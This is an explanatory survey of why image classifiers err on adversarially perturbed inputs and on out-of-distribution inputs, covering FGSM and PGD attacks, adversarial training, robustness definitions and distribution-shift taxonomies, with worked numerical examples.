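# Out-of-distribution errors and adversarial errors near correctly classified inputs

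## Classifiers, test error and where a mistake lies in input space

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) compares two ways such programs fail. In the first, someone alters a photograph of a lion that a neural network labels correctly. The change is too small for a person to notice, but the network now returns "library". In the second, someone gives the network white static, like that on an untuned television, and the network returns "lion" with near certainty.

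The altered lion is an *adversarial example*: an input found by searching for a small change to a correctly classified input that makes the model misclassify it. The static is an *out-of-distribution input* (OOD input), which comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data, and the model's confident "lion" label for it is an *out-of-distribution error*. The contrast between the two examples is imperfect because Nguyen and colleagues also found their static by a search, which reached 99% confidence for only 45 of their network's 1,000 classes. Some smaller networks confidently label plain random noise, with no search needed.

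Out-of-distribution errors and adversarial errors both occur in networks that score well on ordinary tests. The tests miss these errors mostly because of geometry and, to a lesser extent, probability.

### Pictures as points

CIFAR-10, for example, is a widely used collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat or frog. On the collection's home page, Krizhevsky, one of its makers, describes a file format that stores each picture as a row of 3,072 numbers, with 1,024 for red, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the *input space*. A step along one axis changes only one colour value in one pixel, for instance making it slightly redder.

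Each number is one byte, so it has 256 possible values. That makes 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, or roughly a 1 followed by 7,398 zeros. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 of them, and nearly all the others look like static.

A classifier assigns a label to every one of these points. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote it as a function $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \{1, \dots, k\}$, from lists of $m$ pixel values to $k$ labels. This function divides the input space into regions with different labels, separated by surfaces called *decision boundaries*. The boundaries are flat in the simplest classifiers, and extra layers let a network bend them. Since every point gets a label, a ten-class network has to assign even an image of static to one of its ten classes.

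The *error set*, $E$, contains every point $x$ that the classifier labels wrongly, meaning $f(x) \neq c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the true label (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026). This definition works for the altered lion because the picture still shows a lion. Static has no true label on the list, so strictly speaking every answer is wrong, and the interesting question is how confident the classifier is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) counted an answer to noise as an error whenever some class received a probability above 0.5.

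### Confidence

A network doesn't produce those probabilities directly. It first computes a score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function then raises $e$ to the power of each score $o_j$ and divides by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_k \exp(o_k)}$$

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has an example with three classes. Scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog have exponentials of 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier predicts "chicken", and its *confidence* is the largest probability, 0.69.

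Only the differences between scores count. Subtracting 10 from all three makes every score very low but leaves chicken at 0.69. The number measures how far chicken's score exceeds those of cat and dog, so a picture that resembles none of the three can get the same 0.69 as a passable picture of a chicken. Tripling the scores raises chicken to 0.97 without moving the decision boundary. Whether answers at 0.97 are right 97% of the time has to be checked on data, and the result holds only for the kind of data used in the check.

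### How far apart two pictures are

Two distances are commonly used to measure how small a change to a picture is. Both are computed from the differences between the numbers in the original picture and the corresponding numbers in the changed one. The *L2 distance* is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The *L-infinity distance* is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign.

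Suppose a picture consists of four numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Adding 0.1 to all four moves the picture by √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 in L2 and by 0.1 in L-infinity. Adding 0.2 to only one number moves the picture the same distance in L2 but twice as far, 0.2, in L-infinity.

The two distances differ much more when the input has 3,072 numbers. If every number changes by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the L-infinity distance is about 0.004 and the L2 distance is about 0.22. Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for L-infinity on that smallest step. The file discards anything finer, so a classifier should not change its answer when every number changes by less.

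Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares distances between images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. Excluding the 1s, the closest two digits of different classes in L2 are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8, so a 4 can be closer in L2 to a 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. This makes L2 a poor choice for anyone who wants "close" to imply "same digit". In L-infinity, the noisy copy is only 0.3 away, while the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow wanted a distance so that a picture no human has labelled could be given the label of a nearby one, not to ensure that changes were invisible. Researchers write the largest change they allow as ε and call it the *perturbation budget*.

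An image of static, with each of its 3,072 values drawn at random between 0 and 1, lies at an L2 distance of about 16 or more from any photograph, which is about seventy times the 0.22 above.

### What a test measures

A *training distribution* is a process that produces labelled pictures, some kinds often and most kinds almost never. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs. The working assumption is that the training and test pictures are independent draws from the same distribution, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* says that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water", because there is no general reason why data from one distribution should help us predict on another.

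Test error is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong. It estimates the probability that a fresh draw from the distribution $p$ lands in the error set:

$$\mu(E) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[x \in E]$$

As an estimate it is rather good. By the calculation in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, 10,000 test pictures, which is what CIFAR-10 has, fix this probability to within 0.01 either way at 95% confidence. (One standard deviation is at most √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, and the interval takes two.)

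But $\mu(E)$ is an average that weights each part of the input space by how often inputs from the distribution fall there. If a good classifier were changed to label everything in some vast region "frog", and only one draw in a billion fell in that region, the test score would not change. This holds whether the region lies far from every photograph ever taken or consists of thin slivers that pass very close to the test pictures.

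Something like the slivers showed up in one of the first experiments. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits to a test error of 2%. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised the error only to 2.2%. They then searched for a damaging change to each of the same test pictures until the network misclassified every one. These changes averaged 0.062, about the same size as the noise.

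One suggestion for how errors can be rare yet close to correctly classified inputs is that they might resemble the rational numbers, which have zero probability under a random draw from the real line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that errs only on rational numbers. It passes every random test, even though there is an error next to every test point. The example shows that errors can be both rare and nearby, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the analogy was wrong for real networks, where they found errors in broad, continuous regions.

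A better demonstration uses a trained network and data whose distribution is known exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh random points, but a search starting from points on the inner sphere found mistakes at an average L2 distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search stayed on the sphere, so the distribution could in principle have produced all of these mistakes, despite their low probability.

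The mistakes a test catches also say little about the ones it misses. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared test errors with adversarial errors on an artificial visual task where they knew the true border between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, test errors tended to be close to that border, on pictures that people also find hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, often on easy pictures.

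For the same reason, test error also does not measure how a classifier behaves far from the data, where errors can be found without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 1,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. On 93.4% of them it gave some class a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence on those was 84.4%. Nguyen and colleagues favoured an explanation based on the regions a classifier assigns to each class. A classifier of this type has to divide up the whole input space, so the region for "lion" may be far larger than the area containing the training lions, and a point deep inside it, far from any boundary, can get a very confident label. The altered lion, by contrast, lies just across the decision boundary from the original photograph.

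Average error over the distribution is also the wrong measure when someone chooses the inputs. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both parts of the i.i.d. assumption, by picking unusual inputs and by sending the same successful one repeatedly. An error that would occur once in a billion random draws can then occur on every input the classifier receives.

### How the two lines of research began

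According to Goodfellow, classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes until about 2013 that hardly anyone was interested in contrived ones. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues published attacks that used a model's own gradients. Later that year, on 21 December, Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". Nguyen and colleagues followed in December 2014 with work on unrecognisable images. Engineers had long given some classifiers an extra output for "rubbish" inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues, who covered both small perturbations and rubbish inputs in a paper that same month, credited Nguyen's group with reviving interest in such inputs. Both problems persist in newer models. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 experiments on two later image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Using a simpler search of their own, they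 found meaningless images that the models classified with median confidences of 98.0% and 99.6%. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports that small perturbations still change the answers of models that match images with text, and that the confidence in the wrong answer can look normal.

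## Adversarial errors near correctly classified inputs

A search for a small change that makes a classifier err needs a rule for deciding when it has succeeded. The choice of rule hardly matters for the lion image that was classified as "library", because the new label is both wrong and different from the old one. It matters in other cases because, under two of the three common rules, a correct classification can count as an error.

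### Three definitions of success

Let $x'$ be a changed input within the perturbation budget ε of $x$, with $f$ for the model's label and $c$ for the true one, as before. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare $f(x')$ with:

- *Prediction change*: $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The model gives $x'$ a different label from the one it gave $x$.
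- *Corrupted instance*: $f(x') \neq c(x)$. The model's label for $x'$ differs from the true label of the original. The name treats $x'$ as a damaged copy of $x$, and the model's job is to recover the label of the undamaged one.
- *Error region*: $f(x') \neq c(x')$. The label is wrong for $x'$ itself, so $x'$ lies in the error set.

These can disagree even when inputs are single numbers. Suppose the true label is "negative" below 0 and "positive" from 0 upwards, but the model switches at 0.1. With a budget of 0.1, an adversary can move a test point at −0.05 anywhere between −0.15 and 0.05. The model returns "negative" over that whole range, so its answer never changes and always matches the original point's true label. But at 0.03 the true label is "positive", so the model is wrong there.

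A perfect model switches its answer at 0. Moving a test point from 0.05 to −0.03 changes the model's answer to "negative", which is correct at the new position but differs from both the old prediction and the old true label.

| Definition | Model switches at 0.1, test point −0.05 | Perfect model, test point 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | no error found | error found |
| Corrupted instance | no error found | error found |
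| Error region | error found | no error found |

Prediction change also counts some corrections as successful attacks. The model that switches at 0.1 wrongly classifies a test point at 0.05 as "negative". Moving that point to 0.12 changes the answer to "positive", which is correct.

The three definitions agree under two assumptions. *Initial correctness* means that the model classifies the original input correctly, $f(x) = c(x)$, which makes the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions equivalent. *Truth proximity* means that no change within the budget alters the true label, $c(x') = c(x)$, which makes the corrupted instance and error region definitions equivalent. Both assumptions hold for the altered lion.

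Where truth proximity fails, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied random strings of 0s and 1s and rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits, and the model has learned a list of 100 that includes those 4. About half of the 100 bits are 0 in a random string, so it takes about 50 flips to change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". But flipping only the 0s among the 4 bits in the true rule, about two on average, makes "yes" the correct answer while the model still answers "no". The model therefore looks very robust under the prediction-change definition, even though about two flips are enough to cause an error. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong lists like this for many true rules.

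Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. But it requires a true label for $x'$, which is usually unavailable, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Most experiments therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, which requires only the original picture's label, and rely on ε being small enough for truth proximity to hold.

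### Natural, boundary and robust error

The corrupted-instance definition leads to an error rate with two parts. For an input $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the test distribution:

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{P}[f(x) \neq y]$$

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \mathbb{P}[f(x) = y \text{ and } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of the decision boundary}]$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \mathbb{P}[f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x]$$

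These are the *natural error*, the *boundary error* and the *robust error*. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use the identity

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

This holds because every input $x$ that counts towards robust error falls into one of two groups. If the model misclassifies $x$ itself, we can take $x' = x$, and the input counts towards natural error. If the model classifies $x$ correctly but misclassifies some $x'$ within ε of it, the predicted class changes somewhere between $x$ and $x'$, so $x$ is within ε of the decision boundary and counts towards boundary error. No input can be in both groups, so natural error and boundary error add up to robust error.

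Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 10,000 test images wrong before any attack, and a search then flips its answer on 4,700 of the other 9,400. Natural error is 6%, boundary error is 47%, and robust error is their sum, 53%. The search flipped half of the correctly classified images, but boundary error is a share of all 10,000. The 47% and 53% are minimum figures, since a better search might have flipped more.

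Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which the worse classifier has the lower robust error. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε, so truth proximity fails everywhere. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that labels every input "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

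### How a search finds the change

The standard attacks use the model's gradient to choose how to change an input, because there are too many possible changes to try them all. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2^3072 combinations.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest of these attacks, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It uses the *loss*, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ a low probability. Ordinary training computes how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each pixel value instead. This gives a list of 3,072 slopes, the gradient $\nabla_x L$. FGSM discards the sizes of the slopes, keeps their signs, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction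 that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

If a picture consists of four numbers with slopes 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −2.0 and the budget is 0.1, FGSM adds 0.1 to the first and third numbers and subtracts 0.1 from the other two. If the slopes stayed the same throughout the change, the loss would rise by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2.0) = 0.32, and no other change with an L-infinity size of 0.1 could raise it more. FGSM changes the second number by the full 0.1 despite its shallow slope, because this doesn't increase the L-infinity distance.

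Goodfellow and colleagues used one such step to raise a neural network's error on MNIST digits to 89.4%, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of 0.007 per value was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large network, give a different label.

The slopes do not stay the same, however, so the gradient at the original picture can be a poor guide to the loss further away. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it as follows:

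1. Start at a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If any value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

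For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each value change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, in steps of 2. A value that started at 100 and has reached 107 would next go to 109, so the projection returns it to 108.

The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points compared with twenty-step PGD. They also mention a worse case, an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against FGSM at ε = 0.7, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Such robustness is impossible, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into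 the same uniform grey.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search could find much higher losses than PGD does. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, the runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks, but, as they acknowledge, it can't rule out isolated points with far higher loss that can't be reached by following gradients.

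### Why many tiny changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the damage with arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If we add a change $\eta$ to the picture, the score changes by

$$w \cdot \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

Suppose every $\eta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as its weight. Then every product is positive, and the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

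With 3,072 pixel values, weights of +1 or −1 and ε = 0.01, the aligned changes add up to 30.72. If we choose the sign of each change by coin toss instead, the total is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. So the aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. With four times as many pixel values, the aligned total would quadruple, but the typical random total would only double. This fits the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues observed between random noise and changes found by search.

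In a linear model, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised this to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, since their designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. When they moved a digit further in the FGSM direction, a deep network's ten class scores followed straight lines with a few bends. They also tested other models on adversarial examples made for that network. When a linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time.

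Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first objected that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels. With fifty times as many pixels, the aligned change moves the score fifty times as far, but the score was about fifty times as large to begin with. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits looked equally strong.

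They also built a problem that is linear and high-dimensional but has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100 picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. The only way to change its answer is to turn the right half from black to white or back, which also changes the true class.

As an alternative, Tanay and Griffin proposed that decision boundaries often tilt until they lie close to the data. Suppose every input has two coordinates, the class depends on whether the first is above 0, and the second is always 0 in the data. A classifier can use the score $x_1$ or the score $x_1 + 10x_2$ with equal accuracy, so ordinary training data provide no basis for choosing between them. But the point (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 from the first boundary and only about 0.1 from the second,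 so a much smaller change can alter its classification under the second score.

I think their first objection leaves part of the linear account standing.

The gap between aligned and random changes still grows with the number of pixels, regardless of how the score changes. But the objection does refute the claim that high dimension alone makes a classifier fragile.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested how linear real networks are. Many networks consist of units that are either off or linear, so the input space divides into pieces, and the network is exactly linear within each piece. They devised a way to compute every piece that a straight line passes through, and applied it to the lines between test images and their FGSM versions. These lines crossed many pieces, whereas the strict linear account predicts that both ends lie in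 the same piece. For an ordinary MNIST network, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length in a random direction.

A function made of many linear pieces can still be nearly linear if the pieces have similar slopes, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. These differed by over 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed up to five times fewer pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

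These results are strong evidence against the linear account as a full explanation, but weaker evidence against FGSM, which needs only enough of the signs to be right. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD reach similar adversarial examples. At larger budgets their results differ. The arithmetic explains why a change found by search does so much more harm than noise of the same size, but it does not explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

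### Training against the search

Training can include the damaging changes that a search finds. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each training picture with the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the network changed. This reduced an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as we would expect if the effects of the noise mostly cancel when added together. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for the two types of noise tested.

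Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of *adversarial training* in its now standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is a search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer part is a search for weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces them with the results and takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst point, but only if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, and the evidence that the method works anyway is that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

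Adversarial training gives a weak defence if the search for adversarial examples during training is weak. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes failed to learn it under PGD training and assigned every image to the same class.

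Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which is a natural error of 12.7%. PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%, so its robust error was at least 54.2% and its boundary error at least 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how far the prediction can shift within ε. Changing the penalty's weight adjusts the trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness.

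Mądry's objective uses the original label $y$ for every point within ε of an input, so it assumes the corrupted-instance definition. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this is one source of the lost accuracy. They trained a small network on a one-dimensional problem where the true class probabilities were known at every point. Even with 60,000 samples, the network did not converge to those probabilities, because the objective pulled its prediction at each point towards the labels of neighbouring points.

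Pang and colleagues' alternative compares the prediction at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$, as the error-region definition does, so the best possible prediction is the true probabilities themselves. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs. But Pang and colleagues proved that, for suitable measures of distance between predictions, the two versions of robust error differ by at most a constant $C$, the average of the largest shift in the true probabilities within ε. Reducing the usual version therefore helps at first, but in their example, where $C$ was about 0.12, their version began to rise once training pushed the usual one below $C$.

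### When the true class changes and the answer does not

In the one-dimensional example, moving the point from −0.05 to 0.03 changed the true label but not the model's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the same failure in images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call such an input an "invariance adversarial example". This use of "adversarial example" is wider than usual, because the change alters what the picture shows. The model's fault is *excessive invariance*, meaning it ignores differences that change the true label.

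The extreme case is a classifier that returns the same label for every input. If robustness is measured by whether predictions change, this classifier is perfectly robust. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a less trivial example, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust in L-infinity. But it can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one that they read as a 4.

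Ignoring some input dimensions can cause both failures. Jacobsen and colleagues returned to the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, using a classifier that ignored 10 of the dimensions but was almost perfect on test data. They could move a point along the outer sphere until the answer wrongly changed to "inner". They could also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the 10 ignored coordinates, which left the answer the same.

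To test real digit classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit and looked for the nearest training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the digit to resemble that image, within the budget ε, and asked people what it showed. People changed their label for 21% of the images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. When the researchers made the changes by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%.

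For 87% of test images, one model they tested was mathematically guaranteed to return the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with people 60% of the time for the automatic changes and only 12% for the manual ones, and 12% is about as good as guessing among ten digits. The guarantee was sound, but the model kept the original label even when the changes had turned the digit into a different one.

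The 2019 experiments don't clearly show whether robust training makes this failure worse. When edits to a few pixels had changed a digit's class, an undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time. A network built to resist such edits agreed 38% of the time, but another defended network agreed 58% of the time. On the L-infinity pictures, the undefended network and nearly all the defended ones scored 0%, so the comparison was uninformative. The 2020 paper has stronger evidence that robust training makes the failure worse. It reports that even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones.

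Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a better ε cannot remove the conflict. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true class. Under the usual distance measures, some pictures of the same class lie further away than ε*. A model robust only up to ε* may misclassify those pictures, but a model robust beyond ε* must mislabel the nearest picture of another class. In an ImageNet example from Jacobsen and colleagues, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a tennis ball has an L2 size of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry takes a change of only 23.2.

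A distance that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would avoid the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original task, because it would allow every picture to be classified perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. So far the conflict has shown up mainly on MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task where classifiers withstood large changes. They expect the conflict to appear on photographs once classifiers of photographs become as robust.

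## Errors on inputs far from the training distribution

Inspecting a picture cannot establish whether it is out-of-distribution, because the term describes the source of the data, and two sources can produce the same picture. This differs from adversarial examples, which anyone can identify by comparing a picture with its original, given a perturbation budget.

### Why one input can't settle the question

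Suppose the training data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new numbers arrive from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. By definition, every new number is out of distribution. But 0.05 is an ordinary value under both distributions, so someone who sees only that number cannot tell which distribution it came from.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use a pair like this to argue that OOD inputs need not be improbable under the training distribution. The new numbers all fall near that distribution's peak, so their average log-density under it is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues, whose result Zhang and Wischik discuss, found something similar with photographs. A density model they fitted to CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to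 SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10's own test pictures. Their explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

A low density does identify an *outlier*, which is a point that is unusual for one distribution. To decide whether a point is OOD, we have to compare two distributions. If both sources are equally common, the probability that $x$ came from the new one is

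$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x) + p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

At 0.05, the density is 3.52 under the new source and 0.40 under the training distribution, so the probability that the number came from the new source is 0.90. At 0.5, the new source's density is almost zero, so the number almost certainly came from the training distribution, even though it lies further from the centre. No test separates the two sources better than one based on the ratio of these densities. But computing the ratio requires $p_{\text{out}}$, and nobody can write down a distribution for all the unfamiliar pictures a classifier might be given.

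Other definitions also have problems. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) counts an input as OOD if its density under the training distribution is exactly zero. This definition applies to single inputs, but a normal distribution has positive density at every number, so nothing in the example above would be OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) discusses which photographs at different brightness levels should count as OOD, and suggests calling a set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This is unambiguous once someone has picked the threshold, but the same images can be OOD for one classifier and not for another trained on the same data.

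Researchers usually define OOD inputs by choosing two datasets. For example, they might train on CIFAR-10 and count every SVHN image as OOD. The term is therefore relative to the training data, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out: a photograph of a dog is in distribution for a classifier of pets but out of distribution for a classifier of vehicles. The term also covers very different situations, and Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their result holds for only one type.

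### Changes in appearance and new classes

The most common division is between *covariate shift* and *semantic shift*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define both through the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X, Y)$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but the set of labels stays the same and each input keeps its correct label. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were not in the training data. This also changes $P(X)$, so a change in the inputs alone doesn't show which shift has occurred.

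*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a car stays the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the further examples of switching from handwritten to typed characters and from photographs to cartoons. Their example of semantic shift is a cat and dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane, which belongs to neither class.

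*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent, so an input can have either or both. For a driving system trained without bicycles or dark streets, a bicycle at noon is a semantic shift, a familiar car at midnight is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at midnight is both. The term "label shift" is best avoided here because *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses it for new classes, while the safety-assurance paper uses it for a change in $P(Y)$ that leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, as when a clinic sees more pneumonia in winter.

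Researchers also divide unseen classes into *near* and *far*, according to how closely they resemble the known ones. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a set of standard tests, CIFAR-10 counts as near for a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, while handwritten digits and textures count as far. The near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, but the far ones also look obviously different, so "far" combines semantic and covariate shift. FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, is far for CIFAR-100 but near for the handwritten digits of MNIST, because both have plain backgrounds.

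Inputs are harder to recognise as unfamiliar when their classes resemble the training classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) studied how well models can tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images when only one of the two collections is familiar. For a random pair with one image from each collection, the best earlier method gave the unfamiliar image the higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score 85% of the time. A transformer pretrained extensively on other images raised this to 96%.

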